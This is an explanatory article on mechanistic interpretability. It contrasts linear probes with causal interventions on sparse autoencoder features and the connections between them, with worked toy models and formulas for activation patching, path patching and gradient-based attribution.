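# Testing connections between sparse autoencoder features by intervention: what it explains beyond a probe, and what it costs

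## What a probe shows and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Today it focuses mainly on large language models, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use probes and feature-circuit analysis to answer different questions about these models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen piece of information, such as whether a review is favourable, from the numbers inside the model. In feature-circuit analysis, researchers split those numbers into smaller parts, work out which parts influence which, and then change parts and connections to see whether the output changes as expected.

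Probes are the older method. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and researchers extracted features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, often several thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is called an activation, as are the vectors that parts of a layer produce.

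Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ₋₁ is the stream that enters the layer and h′ₗ is the stream once attention has added its output. Applying the rule layer by layer shows that the stream at any depth equals the vector for the input token plus the sum of everything that attention and MLPs have written since. A component in layer 20 can therefore pick up directly what a component in layer 3 wrote. It can also ignore it: nothing in the design guarantees that a later component reads what an earlier one wrote, and a piece of information can sit in the stream with no effect on the output.

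### How a probe works

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use sentiment as their example. A researcher runs the model on texts that people have labelled positive or negative, saves the activation at layer 12 for each text, and fits a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + c)

Here x is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in x, c is a constant, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any score z into a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is positive. Training adjusts w and c to make −log p small on the positive texts and −log(1 − p) small on the negative ones, without changing the language model. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it.

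The researcher then tests the probe on texts it was not trained on. In the example, it labels 92% of them correctly. Guessing would score 50%, since half the texts are positive and half are negative. The result shows that sentiment is "linearly decodable" at layer 12, meaning that a linear rule can recover it from the activations there.

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself rather than the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a probe with enough capacity can learn the labelling task itself, which is one reason to prefer simple linear probes. Even a simple probe can memorise, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task to check for this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as assigning random labels to word types, so that "dog" might always belong to class A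 and "run" to class B. A probe that does well on such labels must have memorised which label goes with each word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) defines selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 92% on sentiment and 90% on random labels, its accuracy would be poor evidence that the model represents sentiment.

These checks improve the measurement of what is decodable. None of them bears on whether the model makes any use of it.

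### Information that is present and information that is used

A good probe can mislead about how a model works in two common ways. First, it may track something that is only correlated with the label. If the positive texts in a sentiment training set are mostly restaurant reviews and the negative ones mostly complaints about airlines, the probe can score well by tracking the topic, and its direction w will be a topic direction labeled as sentiment. Second, the model may compute and store the information but never use it later. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing in 2021 that probes can reach high accuracy on properties a model does not need for its task.

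A clean test of the second possibility needs a task whose correct method is known in full. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) built one in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained very small transformers, with two layers and a single attention head, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. This is different from depth, which is the number of brackets open at a given point. In the string above, depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

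A probe could recover nesting depth from the residual stream, and on harder versions of the task the correlation between its estimates and the true depth was about 0.67. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions the probe had found, the model's accuracy did not drop. They then tested an attention link. When the model closes a bracket, attention in its second layer goes almost entirely to the matching opener. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 0.014.

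The same pattern appeared when the design was trained on template sentences in which other nouns separate a verb from the subject it must agree with. Cutting the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs but not in the fourth, which suggests that the same training can produce more than one solution.

Erasing depth from the stream left the behaviour intact, and nothing in the probe's results indicated that it would. This does not show that depth is useless to these models, because further interventions inside the attention computation indicated that the decodable directions help determine where attention goes. The models are also tiny, and each task requires retrieving a single token, which favours one strong link over many weak ones.

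General-purpose language models show something similar. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a model chose a wrong answer from roughly fifty candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate. The information had reached the final layer but had not determined the output.

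Probe accuracy, whether high or low, is an unreliable guide to which internal values affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied vision transformers that count objects in an image, and used patching, which replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

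A probe also needs labels, so somebody has to name the concept before training starts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give this as a reason to look beyond supervised methods, which fit poorly where nobody can anticipate how a model arrives at a surprising behaviour. For example, somebody who suspects that a hiring classifier relies on gender can train a probe for gender, but that approach won't reveal reliance on something nobody has thought of.

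### Splitting an activation into features

An analysis that does not start from a named concept needs another unit. The neuron, a single number in an activation, is the obvious candidate, but Barez and colleagues explain that a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. This property is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions and so has to spread them over overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, and the analysis needs a method to find them.

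A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of such directions from unlabelled activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. In the notation of Marks and colleagues:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

- x is the activation, a vector of d numbers.
- Each vᵢ is a feature: a direction of length 1 in the same d-dimensional space. The index i runs over the whole dictionary, which is much larger than d. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers.
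- fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this activation. It is never negative, and for most features it is zero.
- b is a constant vector that is the same for every input.
- ε(x) is the SAE error, whatever part of x the sum fails to reproduce.

Training balances keeping the reconstruction close to x, which keeps ε(x) small, against keeping few features active at once. This second goal, sparsity, gives each feature a chance of having a narrow meaning. If a researcher finds that the texts on which feature 4,000 is strong all contain plural nouns, they may label it a plural-noun feature. Training does not assign such labels, so the label is a hypothesis about the feature.

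Some evidence supports intervening on SAE features rather than neurons. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M, SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. The gap may be smaller than early work suggested. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found neurons inside the MLP, where the model expands its vector to a much larger size, to be more interpretable than previously thought. SAE features also don't reliably make probes more accurate. They are useful here because each one is a small, describable target for an intervention.

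Joshi and colleagues stress that many different sparse dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a dictionary's low training error does not show that the model itself uses its features. They cite a study in which automatically written feature descriptions scored well even on networks with random weights. Experiments are needed to determine what a feature does in the model.

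The decomposition makes it possible to take a probe apart. Substituting it into the probe's score gives

w·x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(w·vᵢ) + w·b + w·ε(x)

so the score is a total of contributions, one from each active feature, plus a constant and a remainder. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this to examine a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The model read factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and had to reply True or False. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features of layer 20 twice: by how closely each one lines up with the probe's direction (the size of w·vᵢ), and by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False is to the feature's strength. Of the top 100 features on each list, only 12 were the same.

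Next they removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's own score far more than the shared ones did.

The result is weaker than it first appears. The shared features were selected partly because a gradient had already marked them as influential, so one would expect them to have a larger effect. When the ranking and the removal used different halves of the data, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The first ranking also ignores how strongly each feature fires, so a feature can line up perfectly with w and contribute nothing if its strength is zero. A selection that took strength into account flipped 17.6% of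 the answers, against 6.1% for the features most aligned with the probe. The result comes from only one probe on one model. Still, the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to the features on which the answer depended, and removing features showed which ones mattered.

### Three kinds of evidence

The experiments so far differ in what the researcher does to the model. The table compares them on one task, in which a model has to continue "The boys near the teacher" with "have" and not "has".

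| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Trains a probe to read the subject's number from activations | The number is linearly decodable at that layer | Whether anything later in the model depends on it |
| Intervention on a feature | Removes or replaces a feature that seems to mark plural subjects, then lets the model run on | Changing the feature changes the choice of verb on the prompts tested | The route by which the effect reaches the output |
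| Intervention on a connection | Changes only what one particular later feature receives from the earlier one | The influence passes through that later feature | Whether other routes do the same work, and whether the result holds on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues give the rule for reading such a table. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and hold that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. The sentiment probe shows that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes it. If replacing an attention head's output changes the answer, this shows that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not show that the head *is* the mechanism, since other components might have the same effect.

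Pearl's third rung (not to be confused with the third row of the table) covers counterfactual claims, which concern what the model would have answered on a particular prompt, instead of the answer it gave, if one value had been different. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does not settle such claims, because they also require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. The second and third rungs are harder to separate for a network than for a patient in a medical trial, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one number changed, and the paper's own coding scheme classifies patching on an individual prompt as third-rung. Tests of connections are usually averaged over many prompts, which keeps them on the second rung. They add detail to a causal account but do not show that it is the only one, since several different circuits (graphs of components and the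 connections between them) may pass every test.

Researchers often word their claims a rung higher than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. About one claim in eight could be read as two rungs too high, typically because a probing result was reported with the verb "encodes". Language models coded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases are treated more leniently. The study examined only wording, so it is not evidence that the underlying experiments are wrong.

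An explanation that goes beyond a probe therefore has to identify the intermediate steps and predict the effect of changing each one. For the sentence about the boys, the explanation might be that a feature at "boys" registers a plural subject, later features carry the number past "near the teacher", and a last group raises the probability of "have". Researchers can test each step. If they replace the plural feature with its singular counterpart, the carrying features should change with it and the output should shift towards "has". If they cut the connection between the first and second steps but leave the plural feature in place, the preference for "have" should weaken by roughly the amount that the explanation assigns to that route. If it does not, the explanation omits a route or mislabels a feature.

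## Defining the behaviour and intervening on a connection

To test whether cutting a connection weakens the preference for "have" as predicted, an experimenter first has to choose which prompts to use, how to measure the preference as a number, what value to substitute for the original one, and which parts of the model to hold fixed during the intervention. Different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same connection.

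### The output measure

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so the choice of prompts is part of the definition. An explanation of how a model picks the verb after "The teacher" can't be assumed to apply to "The athlete that the managers like" until it has been tested there.

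Marks and colleagues use subject-verb agreement as a test case. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is" to "are", and they turn this preference into a number:

y(s) = log P("are" | s) − log P("is" | s)

Here s is the prompt and P("are" | s) is the model's probability that the next token is "are". The measure y is positive when "are" is more probable than "is", negative when "is" is more probable, and zero when the two are equally probable.

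A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits z into probabilities with P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(z_v). Both verbs have the same denominator, so it cancels, and y is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector to the stream changes y by roughly the same amount whatever the other components add.

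The same increase in y can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose only the two verbs have any real chance of coming next. Raising y from −1 to 1 lifts the probability of "are" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component that adds 2 to y therefore looks important in the first case and almost irrelevant in the second if its effect is measured by probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because only the component that tips the answer over the threshold appears to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most where the results differ, although they consider accuracy a reasonable choice for a final check on a finished circuit.

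The choice of metric can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on how GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts. One ratio expresses how much of the effect falls on the last token of the subject. It was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When the prompt was corrupted differently, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

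An intervention that damages the model indiscriminately tends to pull the logit difference y towards zero, which can look like a specific effect on the choice of verb. Checking the two log probabilities separately usually reveals the damage.

The measure can also be the strength of a feature inside the model. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no connections led into that feature. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) reran the search with that feature's strength as the measure. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the first layer, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. The original search missed these because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the final output.

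### Pairs of inputs

The usual experiment compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher wants to explain the model's answer on the clean prompt, "The teacher", and takes replacement values from the patch prompt, "The teachers". These differ only in grammatical number, so swapping values between them should single out the parts of the model that deal with number.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the components an experimenter finds depend on the pair of prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", replacing values with those from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that handle the landmark, while using values from an Italian translation helps locate those that handle the language. The method misses components that do the same work in both prompts. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal the components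 that establish that the answer is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts with narrow differences to look for a circuit, and a wide range of prompts to confirm one.

Marks and colleagues also study behaviours with no obvious second prompt and no single wrong answer, such as predicting the comma in a date. For these, the researcher can use the log probability of the correct token as the measure and replace the value with zero or an average. This test is less specific, because a component that supports verbs in general cancels out of the difference between "is" and "are" but counts as part of the explanation when only one correct token is measured.

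### The indirect effect

Let a be one internal value, such as the strength of a feature at one token position. Marks and colleagues define its indirect effect as

IE(y; a; s_clean, s_patch) = y(s_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − y(s_clean)

The notation do(a = a_patch) means that the researcher sets a by hand. The calculation takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The teachers" and save a_patch, the value of a.
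2. Run it on "The teacher" and record y.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, overwrite a with a_patch, let the model recompute everything that depends on a, and record the new y.

Suppose y is −3 on "The teacher" and +3 on "The teachers", and the third run gives −1. The indirect effect is then +2, out of a total difference of 6 between the prompts. The effect is "indirect" because it is the part of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through a.

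Researchers normally average the effect over many pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a small average can hide a large effect on a few inputs, which may mean the model handles those inputs by a different mechanism. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. Running the model three times for every feature would be too slow, so researchers estimate most effects from gradients and use the exact calculation only to check the estimates.

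### Choosing the replacement value

The formula works with any replacement value, but each choice asks something different.

| Replacement | Question it answers | How it can leave the model's normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What changes if the feature is absent? | The feature may never be absent on prompts of this kind |
| Average over a dataset | What does this prompt's particular value add to the typical one? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
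| Value from another input | How much of the difference between the prompts passes through the feature? | The new value may never occur alongside the others |
| Amplified value | Can the feature push the output in a given direction? | The strength may exceed anything that ordinary text produces |

Setting an SAE feature to zero corresponds to its absence because, as Mueller notes, its default value is zero. For most other internal values, zero is an arbitrary choice, since a neuron at zero is not meaningfully "off". The average is a less suitable replacement value for SAE features, because a feature with strength 10 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest has an average of 1, a strength it never has.

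Values from a second prompt give the most controlled comparison, and their effect can be measured against the effect of replacing the whole activation. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made this comparison after editing an activation by subtracting some of the features active on the original prompt and adding some of those active on a counterfactual one. If editing a few features produces most of the change that the full replacement does, those features carry most of the relevant difference between the prompts.

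Amplifying a feature tests a weaker claim about mechanism. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) set a chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature value in the activation, so that it dominates. If amplifying a "references to Paris" feature makes the model write about Paris, that gives the label some support, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature at its usual strength. Bhalla and colleagues found that such edits often made the text less coherent, and that prompting the model worked better. They acknowledge that edited activations may fall outside the range the model normally produces, but expect the approach to remain sound because the residual stream is a sum.

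Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) are more worried in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three common methods, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and the altered activations diverged from the natural distribution in every case. Even values taken from real inputs can combine into an unnatural activation. For example, if all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle.

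Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, the result is the same as it would be without v. An intervention is more worrying when it produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units and two classes, A and B, where the third unit is inactive on every natural input. They add the average difference between the classes to the activations for B. The decision flips to A, but for one of the two B inputs it flips only because the third unit has become active. When they move the edited activation back into the range of natural A activations, the decision no longer flips.

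The example is artificial, and Grant and colleagues do not claim that real experiments with altered activations are wrong. But it means that a successful intervention is weaker evidence when the altered activation looks unlike anything the model normally produces. They suggest checking whether normally inactive units have become active, reporting how far activations have moved, and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

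### From a feature to a connection

Replacing a feature changes everything that depends on it. In the sentence about the boys, let u be the plural-subject feature, d the feature that promotes "have", and m a carrying feature between them. Changing u may alter d directly, through m, or both. The indirect effect of u combines these routes with any that bypass d.

To isolate the connection from u to d, Marks and colleagues ask what value d would take if it received the changed u while everything in between kept its original value:

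d* = d(s_clean | do(u = u_patch, and n = n_clean for every n between u and d))

The effect of the connection is the change in the output when d takes this value:

IE(u→d) = y(s_clean | do(d = d*)) − y(s_clean)

The run that produces the final y overwrites only d and recomputes everything after it. The feature u keeps its original value, so it still affects the output as usual through routes that don't pass through d.

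This is a form of path patching, which researchers first applied to larger components such as attention heads. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it in terms of sender variables, receiver variables and frozen variables, which here are u, d and everything between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues offer another way to picture it. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer:

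G(s) = f₁(f₀(s) + s) + f₀(s) + s

The input s appears four times because there are four routes from input to output. Giving each occurrence its own label makes them separately adjustable:

G = f₁(f₀(s₃) + s₂) + f₀(s₁) + s₀

Feeding a different input to s₃ alone changes what the second layer receives from the first, but not the first layer's own contribution to the output, which depends on s₁.

Intervening on connections can distinguish arrangements that intervening on features cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A and B as whole components gives the same results for both arrangements, but changing the direct connection from A to C has an effect only in the second. A connection is direct only relative to the features in the graph, since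 adding a feature between A and C can turn one connection into two.

### Keeping the SAE error in place

These interventions treat the features as part of the model, although the autoencoder extracts them afterwards, and imperfectly. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction would therefore alter the model's output even if no feature had been changed.

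Their solution is to put the error back. During the run they replace each activation x with its full decomposition, Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x). The output does not change, but the feature strengths fᵢ are now quantities in the calculation that a researcher can set. If the researcher changes the strength of feature i from fᵢ to fᵢ′ and keeps ε at its stored value, the new activation is

x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ

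The intervention moves the activation only along the chosen feature's direction, by the amount the feature's value changes, and leaves unchanged whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

Keeping the error makes the intervention clean, but it doesn't explain what the error contains. Marks and colleagues include the errors in the graph as separate nodes alongside the features. When they measure a connection, they also hold any errors between the two features at their original values. If an error node has a large effect, the dictionary has missed something important at that point.

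### Why the effects of connections need not add up

A model with three features shows how these definitions behave. Let

- u = 1
- m = 3u
- d = ReLU(2u + m − 4), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero
- y = 0.5d

Normally m is 3, d is ReLU(2 + 3 − 4) = 1, and the output is 0.5. Using zero as the replacement value gives three interventions:

- **Remove u entirely.** Then m = 0 and d = ReLU(0 + 0 − 4) = 0, so the output falls by 0.5.
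- **Cut only u→d.** The middle feature stays at 3, and d = ReLU(0 + 3 − 4) = 0. The output falls by 0.5.
- **Cut only u→m.** Now m = 0, but d still receives u directly, so d = ReLU(2 + 0 − 4) = 0. The output again falls by 0.5.

The two connections have effects of −0.5 each, which sum to −1, but removing u altogether has an effect of only −0.5. These results are consistent because feature d needs both inputs to clear its threshold of 4. Losing either input switches d off, and losing the other as well makes no further difference.

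*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an AND gate and contrasts it with the ADDER and the OR gate. Changing the rule for d in the toy model produces all three. The last two columns show the reverse test, which starts with u at zero everywhere and restores it along one connection at a time.

| Rule for d | Remove u | Cut u→d | Cut u→m | Restore u→d only | Restore u→m only |
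|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(2u + m − 4) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER: ReLU(2u + m) | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − 2u − m) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The effects of individual connections sum to the total effect only in the ADDER gate. The OR gate is the most misleading, because cutting either connection alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring connections one at a time finds both, but it misses both connections in the AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore combine cutting and restoring. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions that were both necessary.

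Backup routes are a known problem when removing larger components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other parts of a model made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution, so the removal showed only about 30% of what the component normally contributes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the effects of separate interventions did not sum to their combined effect in a small but real transformer. They studied induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" when the name appeared earlier. For each of an attention head's three inputs, they proposed a short list of routes that should matter, then replaced what arrived by all the others. Tested separately, the three proposals explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the heads' contribution. Their shortfalls from 100% sum to 134 percentage points, but the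 shortfall was only 72 points when all three were tested together. Some of the discrepancy may come from the scoring, which used the absolute size of the change in loss.

Even when u affects d and d affects the output, changing u may leave the output unchanged. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. A researcher who claims that u influences the output through d therefore has to test the whole route as well as each connection.

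## Scoring millions of possible connections

Testing each connection by intervention is practical in a model with three features, but a real language model has far too many connections. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for feature circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers, or 425,984 features in total. A connection runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and there are 325 ways to pick two layers, which gives 325 × 16,384², or about 87 billion, possible connections.

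Most of these connections can be ruled out immediately, because if a feature has a strength of zero on both prompts, swapping one value for the other changes nothing. On a single example, about 10,700 to 31,100 features get a non-zero score. If they were spread evenly across the layers, they would form 55 million to 465 million pairs. At 100 tests a second, testing every pair would take 6 to 54 days for one example, and a typical analysis averages over hundreds of examples.

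### From all features to a short list

Marks and colleagues get around this by estimating effects from gradients, and by discarding most features before they look at any connections. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and the patch prompt, split the activations into features and SAE errors, and save all the values.
2. Backpropagate from the output measure y on the clean prompt. This gives the gradient of y with respect to every feature's strength, meaning how fast y would change if that strength rose slightly.
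3. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the feature's two saved strengths, then average over the dataset. The result estimates the feature's indirect effect.
4. Keep the features whose estimated effect, ignoring its sign, exceeds a node threshold T_N.
5. Estimate the effect of each connection between the features that remain.
6. Keep the connections whose estimated effect exceeds an edge threshold T_E.

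SAE errors go through the same steps, each treated as a single node although it is a whole vector.

When all the prompts follow one template, the word at a given position plays the same role in each, so Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes and average each node's effects over the prompts. In ordinary text, positions don't line up, so they sum a feature's effects over all positions in an example before averaging over examples. The resulting graph has one node for each feature and doesn't show where in the text the feature acted.

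Marks and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, low enough to show the different kinds of feature and high enough that a person could label them all. The size of a published feature circuit therefore partly reflects how much labelling the researchers were willing to do. For agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have"), they used T_N = 0.1 and T_E = 0.01 in Pythia-70M. Since y is a difference of log probabilities, an effect of 0.1 changes the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities by about 10%, and 0.01 by about 1%. The node threshold left 86 nodes, which can form at most 3,655 pairs. They doubled both thresholds for simple agreement in the same model, and used 0.25 and 0.001 for a circuit that predicts "to" after verbs such as "ask".

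Li and Subramani instead keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring nodes in each example, such as the top 10%, and then retain those that recur in at least half of the examples. Using a fixed share avoids choosing a threshold in units of y, but it selects the same number of nodes from each example whether the behaviour depends on few features or many.

Filtering features first saves a lot of computation, but it can miss connections. Suppose a feature raises y by 1 through one later feature and lowers it by 1 through another. Its total effect is zero, so it fails the node threshold, and the algorithm never scores either connection. Features that matter only to an intermediate step can be filtered out in the same way, as the early number features were in Mueller's analysis of list continuation.

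### Estimating a feature's effect from a gradient

Steps 1 to 3 are called attribution patching. For an internal value a, the estimate is

ÎE(a) = (∂y/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. If a feature has strength 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the patch prompt, and y rises by 0.4 per unit of strength, the estimated effect is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The calculation needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Backpropagation works out all the gradients in a single sweep from the output to the input, so the cost in passes is the same for ten features as for ten thousand.

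When there is no second prompt, a_patch is zero and the formula estimates the effect of removing the feature.

The estimate assumes that y changes at a constant rate from a_clean to a_patch. Marks and colleagues compared it with exact interventions on 30 prompts and found it generally accurate for both features and errors. The main exceptions were the MLP in the first layer and the residual stream in the early layers, where it underestimated the true effects. Li and Subramani explain that this can happen when the gradient is close to zero at a_clean, which makes the score small even if y would change a lot further along.

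Integrated gradients reduce the problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the two values and averaging:

ÎE(a) = (a_patch − a_clean) · (1/N) Σ ∂y/∂a at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 (the patch value) to 0.9 (just short of the clean value) in steps of 0.1. They found this version significantly more accurate in the early layers and used it for their experiments.

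The toy model from the previous section shows the difference. Its later feature d depends on u both directly and through m = 3u, and y = 0.5d. The table compares the two estimates with the actual effect of lowering u from 1 to 0. The estimates treat the slope of ReLU as zero at an input of exactly 0, as standard software does.

| Rule for d | Actual effect of removing u | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
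|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(2u + m − 4) | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| ADDER: ReLU(2u + m) | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.25 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − 2u − m) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the OR gate, attribution patching misses the feature because d is already at its maximum, so a small change in u has no effect. Integrated gradients find it because some of the ten points lie where d does respond. For the AND gate, attribution patching gives five times the true effect. It extrapolates from the initial rate at which d falls, but d reaches zero after u has dropped by a fifth and stays there. Integrated gradients with ten steps are also inaccurate here, but the error is much smaller and shrinks as N grows.

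The extra accuracy requires more than ten backward passes. Changing one feature alters the features that depend on it, so Marks and colleagues can process many features together only if none lies downstream of another. The amount of computation therefore grows with both N and the number of successive stages in the model. A 26-layer model with three dictionaries per layer could require up to 78 stages of ten gradient calculations each.

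Li and Subramani use a variant that takes less compute. They move the embeddings of the whole prompt from the corrupted version to the clean one in five steps and average the gradients of all components along the way. This produces all the scores together, but each gradient is measured with activations changed throughout the model, which is a different experiment from changing one feature. They also tested a method that alters the rules of backpropagation, and its scores for attention heads and MLPs correlated only weakly with those from integrated gradients.

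Gradient scores predict the effect of an intervention better than a probe's weights do, but their numerical values become unreliable when the intervention is large. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that gradients closely predicted the measured effect of small changes to SAE features, and did so better than probe weights. At five times the reference scale, the measured rate of change differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. When features were removed completely in the same study, gradients computed separately for each prompt had a lower average error than a probe's predictions in every model tested, and gave the right sign much more often.

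### The connection score

The effect of a connection from u to d involves two changes. Replacing u changes d, and the change in d then changes y. Marks and colleagues approximate each with a gradient and multiply them:

score(u→d) = (∂y/∂d) · (∂d/∂u, with everything between u and d held constant) · (u_patch − u_clean)

The last factor is how much u changes between the prompts. The middle factor converts that into a change in d, counting only u's direct influence on d. The first factor converts the change in d into a change in y, counting every route from d to the output.

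Suppose a plural-subject feature u has strength 0 on "The boy near the teacher" and 4 on "The boys near the teacher". If each unit of u directly adds 0.5 to a later feature d, and each unit of d adds 0.3 to the preference for "have", the score for the connection from u to d is 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6.

The formula takes little compute for the same reason that attribution patching does. One backward pass from d gives its gradient with respect to all the earlier features at a given location. The compute needed therefore grows mainly with the number of later features that pass the first filter, and much more slowly than the number of pairs.

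In the toy model with the AND rule, the gradient of y with respect to d is 0.5, the gradient of d with respect to u is 2 when m stays fixed, and u changes by −1. The score for u→d is therefore 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −1, and the score for u→m is −1.5. The scores make u→m look more important, but cutting either connection alone lowers y by only 0.5.

The two scores add up to −2.5, the score attribution patching gives for u as a whole. The chain rule guarantees this agreement, so finding it in a real graph is not evidence that the scores are right.

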